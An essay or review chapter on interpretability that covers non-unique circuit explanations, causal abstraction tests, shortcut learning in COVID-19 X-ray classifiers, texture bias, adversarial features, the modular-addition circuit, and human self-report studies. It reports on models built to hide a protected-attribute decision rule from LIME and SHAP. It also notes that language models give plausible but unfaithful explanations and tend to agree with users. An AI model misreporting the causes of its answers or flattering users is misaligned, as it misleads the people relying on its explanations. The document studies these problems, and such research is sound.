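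*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its input X into two units, A and B, and outputs A OR B. The candidate explanations are "A alone", "B alone", "both" and "neither", and each one predicts the output the network would give if the omitted units were set to 0. "A alone", "B alone" and "both" all correctly predict the network's output for every X. Preferring the simplest explanation leaves a tie between "A alone" and "B alone". No rule that treats the two units alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

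Asking what the network would output under interventions does settle the matter. If someone forced A to 1 while X is 0, the network would output 1, but "B alone" predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Forcing B to 1 eliminates "A alone" in the same way, so only "both" remains. Adding questions can shrink the set of explanations that answer every question correctly, but can never enlarge it. The hard part in a large network is knowing which interventions will separate the candidates.

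The general form of this reasoning is an average error for each explanation e:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

Here D measures the distance between two answers. The researcher chooses the questions, the kinds of explanation to consider and the measure D. *The Dead Salmons* holds that no explanation of a network is correct independently of these choices, but that once they are made, finding the best explanation is an "objective inference problem". If several explanations tie for the lowest error, a researcher should report all of them.

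### A test for higher-level descriptions

Causal abstraction is the main proposal for testing whether a simple algorithm describes what happens inside a network. The algorithm's outputs must match the network's, and its steps must respond to interventions in the same way as the parts of the network that supposedly carry them out.

Suppose someone proposes that a network that adds three numbers first adds a and b, stores the sum in certain units, and then adds c. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then reruns it on (1, 2, 3) with those units overwritten by their values from the (4, 5, 6) run. If the units hold the sum of a and b, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If they hold only b, it will output 1 + 5 + 3 = 9, and the proposal fails. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and they score a proposal by the share of swaps whose outputs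 match its predictions. Forcing A to 1 in the network with two pathways was the same kind of swap, since A is 1 when X is 1.

A perfect score on this test doesn't rule out a rival algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on their XOR network, and both passed. They found 159 different ways of matching the algorithms to the network's units, all with perfect scores. They note that the score falls short of full causal abstraction, which would require the description to account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out.

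The way a tester matches units to steps has a more serious weakness. *The Dead Salmons* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations even for random, untrained networks. A very flexible rule for translating the values of units into steps of an algorithm can itself perform the computation that the researcher then credits to the network, much as an elaborate enough code key can turn any string of letters into a message. The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons* proposes running the same method on a randomised network and checking whether the result for the trained one is any better. Restricting the translation to simple rules also helps, but the restriction is an assumption that the researcher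 should report.

### What researchers conclude from this

A realist can hold that the network implements one particular algorithm and that current tests are too weak to find it. *The Dead Salmons* doesn't dispute this, but points out that a realist needs evidence that favors that algorithm over the alternatives, which nobody has in the common cases. Others doubt that uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which make the same predictions from different basic quantities. If a circuit lets an engineer predict and control a network, the existence of a second circuit that works equally well may not be a problem.

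Several philosophers go further and accept explanations that are partly false. Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), compares explanation methods to idealized scientific models. A physicist may treat the molecules of a gas as points that don't attract one another, which is false but helps people understand why pressure rises with temperature. A simplified stand-in for a network could be useful in the same way. Páez similarly wants to replace the goal of explanation with understanding, measured by how successfully someone can use the system, and would accept surrogates that are "true enough". Both positions allow some falsehood, but explanations still have to be tested on the model. A physicist can check where treating molecules as points stops working, and a surrogate that attributes the model's output to the lung when the model is responding to a metal letter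 is wrong about something that matters to a doctor.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends explanations that a separate procedure produces after training, focusing on their use in science. Oh distinguishes the natural phenomenon, the model that approximates it, and the explanation that approximates the model. Critics usually compare the explanation with the model, but Oh argues that scientists care more about how the explanation relates to the phenomenon, and that a rough explanation can still suggest a hypothesis worth testing in a laboratory. This seems right, and a successful experiment would teach the scientist something about nature. But it wouldn't show that the model had used the mechanism in question, because an inaccurate explanation can also lead to a correct hypothesis by luck.

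Mattioli and colleagues take a step back and sort explanation methods by what their inventors assumed about explanations. They use four groups:

| Group | Assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical positivist | An explanation exists, and people can read it fully from the model | Gradients of the output |
| Contemporary realist | An explanation exists, but people see it only from some standpoint | LIME, SHAP |
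| Interpretive | An explanation exists only in human minds | HINT, which uses human annotations in training |
| Postmodern | An explanation exists only as a comparison | Integrated Gradients, which compares the input with a baseline |

They warn that comparing methods across groups may be difficult or even meaningless. The classification helps show that small technical changes can alter what a heatmap means, as the choice of baseline does for the bank payment. But a method doesn't always stay in one group. DeepLIFT counts as postmodern on its own but realist when SHAP uses it with reference inputs from the training data.

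The methods in the interpretive group are built on the assumption that a good explanation is one that agrees with people. Mattioli and colleagues describe this as the inventors' assumption and say that they are not judging whether the methods are correct. Building a method on an assumption doesn't make the assumption true of a model, so these methods don't show that human rationales explain a model correctly. HINT at least acts on the model, by using people's annotations to change what it attends to, but someone would still have to test whether the change worked.

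### Scoring without a reference explanation

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* judges explanations without comparing them to a reference explanation. One of its reasons is the familiar objection that a human annotation stays the same when the model changes.

The paper's alternative, called AXE, scores an explanation by how well the features it names predict the model's output. For a given case, it takes the most important features according to the explanation and finds the cases in the data most similar on those features alone. If the model's predictions for these neighbours match its prediction for the original case, the explanation scores well. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever x1 is positive and ignores x2. Cases with a similar x1 will nearly all have the same output, so an explanation that names x1 scores well. An explanation that names x2 scores little better than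 chance, because cases with a similar x2 will have mixed outputs.

The researchers tested AXE on models built to fool LIME or SHAP. Each model based its decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but behaved differently on artificial inputs so that the explanation would name a harmless feature. In all ten comparisons, which used data on credit and crime, AXE rated the explanations that named the protected attribute higher. Two older scores, which measure how the output changes when the inputs are altered, together got half of their comparisons wrong.

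The success is impressive, though the tests covered only tabular data and models that used a single feature. AXE also measures how well features predict the model's output, not whether the model uses them. If a table records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit and the model reads only the Celsius column, an explanation that names Fahrenheit will score just as well, because both columns pick out the same neighbours. AXE needs no ground-truth explanation, but every score depends on the model's outputs.

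### Why plurality does not bring human explanations back

Several explanations of one prediction can be correct, but the model's function still rules out most candidates. Whether a person's explanation is correct depends on that function, not on the person's opinion. Suppose a bank clerk says the payment was suspicious because of the recipient's name, which the model doesn't receive. Removing the name changes nothing, its Shapley value is 0, and the name alone doesn't produce a flag, so the clerk's reason is wrong by all three tests. If the clerk had mentioned the foreign destination instead, that would be correct as a sufficient reason but incorrect as something the flag depended on.

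L(e) compares an explanation with the network's answers. Redefining the error to use human rationales, so that D measures the distance between the explanation and what a person would say, would remove the network from the formula. The formula would then measure how well the explanation describes the person.

Besides deciding which question to ask, people may choose the most readable of several explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons* recommends taking readers' limits into account, since people can follow only a handful of interacting parts in their heads. Choosing for readability makes the explanation easier to use, but no more accurate than the others that fit equally well.

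When many interpretations fit a network, resemblance to human reasoning is a weaker reason to trust any one of them. Some 45,500 interpretations of one tiny network all passed the same test, so a researcher who looks for one that resembles how a person would solve the problem has a good chance of finding it. The resemblance would then reflect the number of candidates, and only a further intervention on the network could show whether the human-like one deserved to be singled out.

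## Examinations of trained models that reach answers by routes people do not take

Real classifiers have behaved much like the invented X-ray classifier that relied on a hospital's metal letter. In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and examined what those networks relied on.

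### Letters and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

The developers of the earlier networks had taken their X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and the rest from another, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement, taking positive cases from a repository of 408 images copied from scientific articles and websites, and negative cases from 112,120 images taken at one American hospital. They also assembled a collection from the Valencia region of Spain, in which they expected fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from similar places.

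They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1. DeGrave and colleagues found an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the collection used in training. On images from the other collection, the AUC was 0.76 for networks trained on one of the two collections and 0.70 for networks trained on the other. Measured from the level of guessing, the drop is large:

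same collection: 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49

other collection: 0.76 − 0.5 = 0.26, or 0.70 − 0.5 = 0.20

The networks had lost about half of their predictive performance. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of networks because chance variation in training can produce different networks from the same instructions.

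A network can perform worse at a new hospital even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. For example, the X-rays that doctors publish in articles may show unusually clear signs of disease, which would make the Spanish images harder to classify. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and performance still dropped. Simpler networks also did no better at the new hospitals.

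Heatmaps of the networks often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Because heatmaps can be inaccurate, the researchers also edited the images. They swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, and in another negative X-ray they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive images. The network's outputs, converted from log odds to probabilities, changed as follows.

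| Edit | Predicted probability of COVID-19 before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's letter | 0.000001 | 0.50 |
| Positive image receives the negative image's letter | 0.99995 | 0.99 |
| Negative image has its shoulders moved up | 0.00001 | 0.008 |

As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the letters. Only four of those swaps raised the negative image's score more than the letter swap did, and none lowered the positive image's score more. The letter therefore affected the output, but the positive image still scored 0.99 without it, so the network also used other information in the image.

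Some of the remaining performance probably came from real signs of disease. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, and when the team trained another network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones, it changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, as well as the letters and borders. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of COVID-19. They inferred this rather than measuring it directly, partly because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. For example, if more men than women in both collections had the disease, a network that recognised a patient's sex would do better than chance on both. In a 2021 news article from the Allen School, the computer science school where the team worked, DeGrave said that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent".

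Later work suggests that the shortcuts depend heavily on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect particular shortcuts in collections of COVID-19 X-rays. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of a popular public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

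### A cat with an elephant's skin

A metal letter has nothing to do with the lungs, so a doctor will call a network's reliance on it a fault. Networks can also differ from people in how they use the object itself. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combined the shape of one category with the surface of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The people saw each image for 0.3 seconds, then chose one of 16 categories. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

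When people chose either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 42.9 per cent for the network AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither category, which were common because many of the artificial images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

The training data seem to explain much of the difference. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of a whole animal. The correct label was still among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, so a network can classify many of them without learning shapes. The researchers then redrew the photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which removed the useful textures but mostly kept the shapes.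 On these images, the small-patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10 per cent. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when trained on the original photographs.

The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so their percentages are weak evidence about current image models. The retraining result will probably stay relevant longer, because it shows that one architecture can learn either route depending on its training photographs.

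The experiment also exposes a weakness of overlap scores. In a normal photograph, a cat's fur and shape occupy the same pixels. A human mask of the cat would therefore score about equally high against a heatmap from a network that used the fur and one from a network that used the shape, although only the network that used the shape recognised the cat the way a person does.

### Training on labels that look wrong

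In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that classifiers learn partly from patterns that people can't see. Their evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. They propose that the alterations change patterns that help predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as malfunctions.

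They define a feature f as any number calculated from an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this remains true after an opponent makes the most damaging small change δ to every image:

useful: average of y · f(x) is above 0

robust: average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) is above 0

A non-robust feature is useful for classification, but small changes to the input can reverse what it indicates. Suppose a photograph consists of 3,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and a feature f adds up half of them and subtracts the other half. Suppose f is usually about +10 for dogs and −10 for cats. Lowering each number that f adds by 0.01, and raising each number it subtracts by 0.01, lowers f by 3,000 × 0.01 = 30. A dog's +10 becomes −20, although a person would still see the same dog.

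To test whether a network can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, picked another label at random, such as "cat", and altered the photograph imperceptibly until an already trained network classified it as a cat. They then stored the altered photograph under the label "cat". They repeated this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

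A person could not learn what a cat looks like from this set. The new network trained on it still correctly classified 63.3 per cent of the ordinary photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and training on the original photographs gives 95.3 per cent.

The alterations might also have strengthened some visible features slightly, and a follow-up study by Goh found a small effect of this kind. A stricter version of the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues deals with this objection. They assigned labels by a fixed rule instead of at random, so that every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible dogs would then label every real dog a cat and score close to zero. The network they trained scored 43.7 per cent, and 64.4 per cent on a restricted version of ImageNet, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible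 alterations.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful as long as models depend on such features. This is slightly too strong. A person can understand the statement "the output depends on a faint pattern spread over the whole photograph", even though nobody could have marked that pattern as a reason for the label.

Later papers have narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people and the network would share some evidence, even if they used it differently. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, reasoning that if they were as good as natural ones, a network should also be able to learn good general representations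 from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular network that don't correspond to any pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases. Their experiment requires only that some adversarial examples rest on predictive patterns, and the 43.7 per cent is hard to explain if none did.

### Predicting race from medical images

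In the cases so far, people could do the task and give reasons for their answers. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict from an X-ray whether a patient had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one.

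The team trained networks on one of three large collections of chest X-rays and tested them on another. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the racial group and the pair of collections. The COVID-19 classifiers had dropped to 0.70 or 0.76 in the same kind of test, so a quirk of one hospital is less likely to explain these networks' performance.

Gichoya and colleagues looked for a more ordinary explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. But a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which may mean that disease matters more than the other tests suggest.

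They also tried to find where in the image the information was. A ninth of the picture was usually enough for almost the same performance. When they covered the regions that a heatmap highlighted, performance fell, but the AUC stayed at 0.67 or above. They then filtered out so much coarse detail that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the images were X-rays, and networks trained on these images still performed well.

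An evaluator can't calculate an overlap score for these networks, because a radiologist who can't do the task can't mark the parts of the image that support the answer. A researcher could still test an explanation by changing the image, but Gichoya and colleagues couldn't identify a specific feature the networks relied on.

The study's main results do not include a test of radiologists, so the claim that they can't do the task rests on professional opinion. The researchers also trained these networks specifically to predict race. The results therefore show that the information is available to a network, but they don't show that a network trained to diagnose pneumonia uses it. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that diagnostic models appear to use it, but they base this on earlier reports of unequal performance between racial groups.

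Later results are mixed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar experiment with ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well, but they predicted race less accurately and did poorly at other institutions. The paper attributes what success they had to known differences between the groups of patients. But *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity using only vital signs, such as pulse. If an ordinary difference between patients explained the X-ray result, radiologists might be able to learn the task, and a human rationale would then exist.

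### Addition by rotation

Nobody has written out the full decision process of any of the networks above. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) came close for a small transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. The network had learned to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Given 100 and 50, a person would probably add them to get 150, then subtract 113 to get 37. The network also outputs 37, but it computes the answer using sines and cosines.

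The method is easier to follow with a modulus of 5. Take 3 + 4, which is 7, or 2 after subtracting 5. The network places the numbers around a circle, so that each unit is 360 / 5 = 72 degrees. The number 3 is then at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288 degrees. The network represents each position by its cosine and sine:

3: cosine −0.809, sine −0.588

4: cosine 0.309, sine −0.951

It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

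cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = −0.182 + 0.769 = 0.588 (rounded)

These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the position of 2. Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the combined position.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
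| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

The number 2 gets the highest score. Since 7 and 2 are the same point on the circle, this method never subtracts 5.

With 113 positions on the circle, consecutive numbers are only about 3.2 degrees apart, so the answer next to the correct one would score 0.998 instead of 1. The network avoids this near-tie by adding up scores from five circles, on which consecutive numbers are separated by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times that angle. The correct answer scores 1 on every circle, while the answer next to it scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and its neighbour about −2.

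Nanda and colleagues noticed regular waves in the network's weights, then tested the description by intervening. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the network's error. Removing all the other frequencies reduced the error by 70 per cent, as one would expect if they were noise. When the team replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with values calculated from the formulas, the error rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy didn't change. These results don't rule out every other description, but any alternative would have to account for why only these five frequencies matter.

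The network learned from 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers. Early in training it memorised them, so it answered those pairs correctly but failed on most others. Over several thousand further passes through the data, the rotation method gradually replaced memorisation, while performance on the training pairs stayed the same. The network gave the same correct answers by two different processes, and nobody could have noticed the change from those answers alone.

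Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse a tiny network that does one task, and they say that larger models use more circuits. Later studies have extended the result to other small networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same kind of method in a network that reads its inputs one after another, and confirmed it by intervening on the weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same sum, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that they share. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong in its details about another, even if both add correctly.

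### How far the cases reach

These studies don't show how often models and people use different processes, because the researchers mostly chose cases where they expected a difference. According to the Allen School article, DeGrave's team suspected a problem with the COVID-19 classifiers before testing them. Researchers have also found similarities between models and people. Nanda and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned many human chess concepts during training. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on painted photographs relied on shape almost as much as people did in many categories.

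Human explanations can't serve as ground truth if a model may have reached its answer by a different route. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, as the COVID-19 classifiers with an AUC of 0.99 show, and a familiar-looking heatmap may not either. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux report that their network's heatmaps marked areas that radiologists also considered important, but their experiments showed that the database it had learned from biased its results.

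## Self-reports by people and language models, tested against known causes

DeGrave's team had to edit X-rays to find out what their networks relied on, because a classifier outputs a label without a reason. A person who labels an image can also give a reason, and so can a language model, which is a network trained to continue text, when a user asks for one. If these reasons correctly identified what caused the answers, researchers would need to do much less editing. Psychologists have been testing whether people can correctly report the causes of their own answers since at least the 1970s.

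In many of the tests, experimenters vary one possible cause of a choice, such as where an object lies on a table, and compare the choices people make under each condition. This intervention shows whether the cause had an effect without relying on people's own explanations. The experimenters then ask people for their reasons and check whether the cause is among them.

### Stockings, detergent and a passage from a novel

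The best-known test is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when giving a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers found the effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of garments.

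In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave one as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mother used it, or they liked the box.

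When the experimenters asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. To test whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of people who reported an influence by the number whom the pair had probably influenced. Suppose 20 of 100 students who learned the pair answer "Tide", compared with 10 of 100 who didn't. The pair then accounts for about 10 answers. If 5 students report an influence, the ratio is 5 / 10, or 50 per cent. If 18 do, it is 180 per cent, and at least 8 of them are wrong. The actual ratios for the eight target words ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so the students' agreement was a poor guide to which words had been affected.

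People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who read the description only afterwards predicted almost the same effect as those who had read it earlier reported.

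If people who did not have an experience describe its effects as well as people who did, both groups are probably drawing on shared ideas about what affects readers. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked about their own thinking judge whether something is a plausible cause of what they did. Their reports will then be right only when the real cause is both noticeable and expected. In the terms used for models, such reports are plausible even when they are not faithful.

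The experiments have limits, most of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And a student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have correctly named a different cause, since about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway. The experiment could show that the group's reasons left something out, but not that any one student's reason was false.

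### Reasons for a choice that the person did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect errors in individual people's self-reports. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

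Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. They noticed at most 26 per cent when every form of detection was counted, including what they said in an interview afterwards. They were no more likely to notice a swap between two quite different faces than between two similar ones, though people who had unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps.

In most of the remaining trials, people explained a choice they hadn't made. Three raters who didn't know which trials were which found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ordinary ones. Some explanations referred to features that only the wrong face had. One participant had picked a blonde woman but gave dark hair as a reason. A few explanations instead fit the original choice, as when one person praised a smile while holding the photograph of a solemn face. Johansson and colleagues called the effect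 choice blindness, and raised the possibility that people make up reasons for their ordinary choices as well. The swaps alone don't establish that, because a swap removes the thing the person was choosing, which doesn't happen when an annotator marks words in a film review.

In later experiments with different materials and settings, the proportion of swaps that people detected varied a good deal. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the task on a computer in Singapore. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) used jam and tea, and *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* used answers on a rating scale.

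| Experiment | What the experimenters changed | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | The chosen face | 13 per cent at the time, at most 26 per cent in all |
| *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations* | The chosen face, on a screen | 16.9 per cent at the time |
| Hall et al. | The chosen jam or tea | No more than a third |
| *Memory impairment is not sufficient* | A rating on a scale | 40.5 per cent |

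Even with cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half of the swaps.

Researchers still disagree about what choice blindness reveals about self-knowledge. *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) compares two interpretations. Either people are mistaken about what they chose, or their choice has changed and they haven't noticed. The Singapore study gives some support to the second interpretation, because participants' preferences shifted for a few minutes towards the face they were led to believe they had picked.

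*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct challenge. Grassi and colleagues suspected that people often notice the swap and say nothing, perhaps from politeness or because they think they pressed the wrong key. In two computer experiments with a total of 64 people, they swapped 8 of 30 choices and measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant reported a swap, and many participants later identified swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time. Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps without reporting them. That seems a little strong, since a pupil might respond to a mismatch before the person is aware of it, and some comparisons had very few participants (11 in one case).

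If they are right, people know their own choices better than the first experiments implied, but their stated reasons are no more reliable. Someone who notices that the photograph is the wrong one and explains the choice anyway is knowingly giving a reason that didn't produce it. Whether or not people notice the switch, a fluent and detailed reason is weak evidence about how they decided.

### Conditions under which people report well

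Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with an expert interviewer who guided people through a description of their choice (*A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, 2013). These people detected the swap in 80 per cent of cases, compared with at most 26 per cent in the original experiment. If Grassi and colleagues are right, some of this improvement may have come from a patient interviewer making people more willing to speak up. Recognising a swap also shows that someone remembers what they chose, which is easier than knowing what made them choose it.

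The strongest evidence that people can know how they weigh attributes when they choose comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality or nearby traffic. They then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the weights from the choices alone, by finding the values that best predicted what each participant chose.

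The correlation between the stated and estimated weights, where 1 means perfect agreement in pattern and 0 means none, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 across participants in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many people in the studies of homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding such people lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The relationship was weaker for how people combined the attributes, such as by looking only at the most important one.

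Morris and colleagues also tested the idea that accurate reports are just good guesses. They showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurately estimating that participant's weights. The observers were less accurate than the participants. Shared ideas about what matters in a home would have helped both groups equally, so the participants seem to have known something more about themselves.

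The result probably holds best for choices like these, where the possible causes are listed on the screen. Participants reported on the same nine attributes they had just compared, and the form did not ask about other influences, such as position. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to report causes accurately when the causes are noticeable and plausible. An annotator who marks words in a film review is somewhere between the renters and the shoppers, because the words are visible but nobody has listed the other influences.

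*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection on different grounds, arguing that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper could then be right about how she decided without knowing how the items' position affected her choice. This may well be a sound defence of introspection, but an explanation of a prediction has to identify the prediction's causes, and an introspective report of this kind need not identify causes.

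### Reasons that annotators attach to labels

*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) applies this psychology to the human rationales that researchers collect for text. Tan argues that people who can give the right label can't necessarily explain it. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does.

People may not be able to make the prediction either. Tan distinguishes emulation tasks, in which a model learns to reproduce human judgements, from discovery tasks, in which the labels come from the world. Judging whether one sentence follows from another is an emulation task. Predicting how popular a tweet will be, or whether a treatment will work, is a discovery task, and a model may find patterns there that people don't recognise. The networks that identified patients' race from X-rays are an extreme case,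 since radiologists could offer no rationale.

Annotators also give explanations for wrong labels and for tasks they do badly. Tan takes this as a reason to doubt that human explanations can serve as ground truth. An explanation of a wrong label may honestly describe how the annotator decided, but it can't explain why the right label is right, and readers may not be able to tell this from its wording.

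Annotators can label an example correctly and still explain it poorly. Tan's paper gives an example from a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes several bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and the second states that the bikers are on a stone road. The second follows because it repeats part of the first, but the annotator wrote, irrelevantly, that the spectators imply a bike competition. Other annotators just restate the second sentence. Tan thinks some incompleteness is unavoidable, since nobody sets out every step from first principles.

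The words annotators mark also depend on what they are asked. In one study of film reviews, researchers asked for the most important words "that would tell someone to see the movie". In another, annotators had to mark all words that reflected the sentiment. The first instruction has annotators justify a settled label to someone else rather than explain how they arrived at it. For personal attacks, researchers ask people to highlight the attack, so there is nothing to highlight in a harmless comment. Sen, Samory and colleagues, in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, add that there is no standard wording for the instructions, and ask whether the same person would give the same explanation twice.

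Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, surveyed research on human rationales and found that agreement on them is often low, though usually better than chance, even among annotators who agree on the label. In a legal dataset, some annotators reasoned from the whole document and others marked the bare minimum. Another study found systematic differences between demographic groups. If two people reach the same label for different reasons, each rationale might faithfully describe its author's reasoning.

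Herrewijnen and colleagues are more optimistic about how well annotators know their own reasons. Their survey treats annotators, who usually mark reasons while labelling, as having direct access to their own decision process. Asking for highlights at most doubles the time annotators need, from which some researchers tentatively conclude that annotators form the reasons anyway while choosing the label. But the timing is also consistent with people quickly making up a plausible reason, as the shoppers seem to have done. The survey also reports that asking for reasons reduces labelling mistakes because annotators think harder, so the request can change the process they are supposed to describe.

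### Language models that leave out the cause

A language model learns from human writing, which includes many people's reasons for their answers. When a user asks it to explain an answer, it can write what a person would write, whatever caused the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that these explanations are more convincing because developers train models to give coherent and helpful replies, and because models tend to agree with their users. Reading an explanation closely is therefore a poor test of what caused the answer, and researchers have gone back to the psychologists' design.

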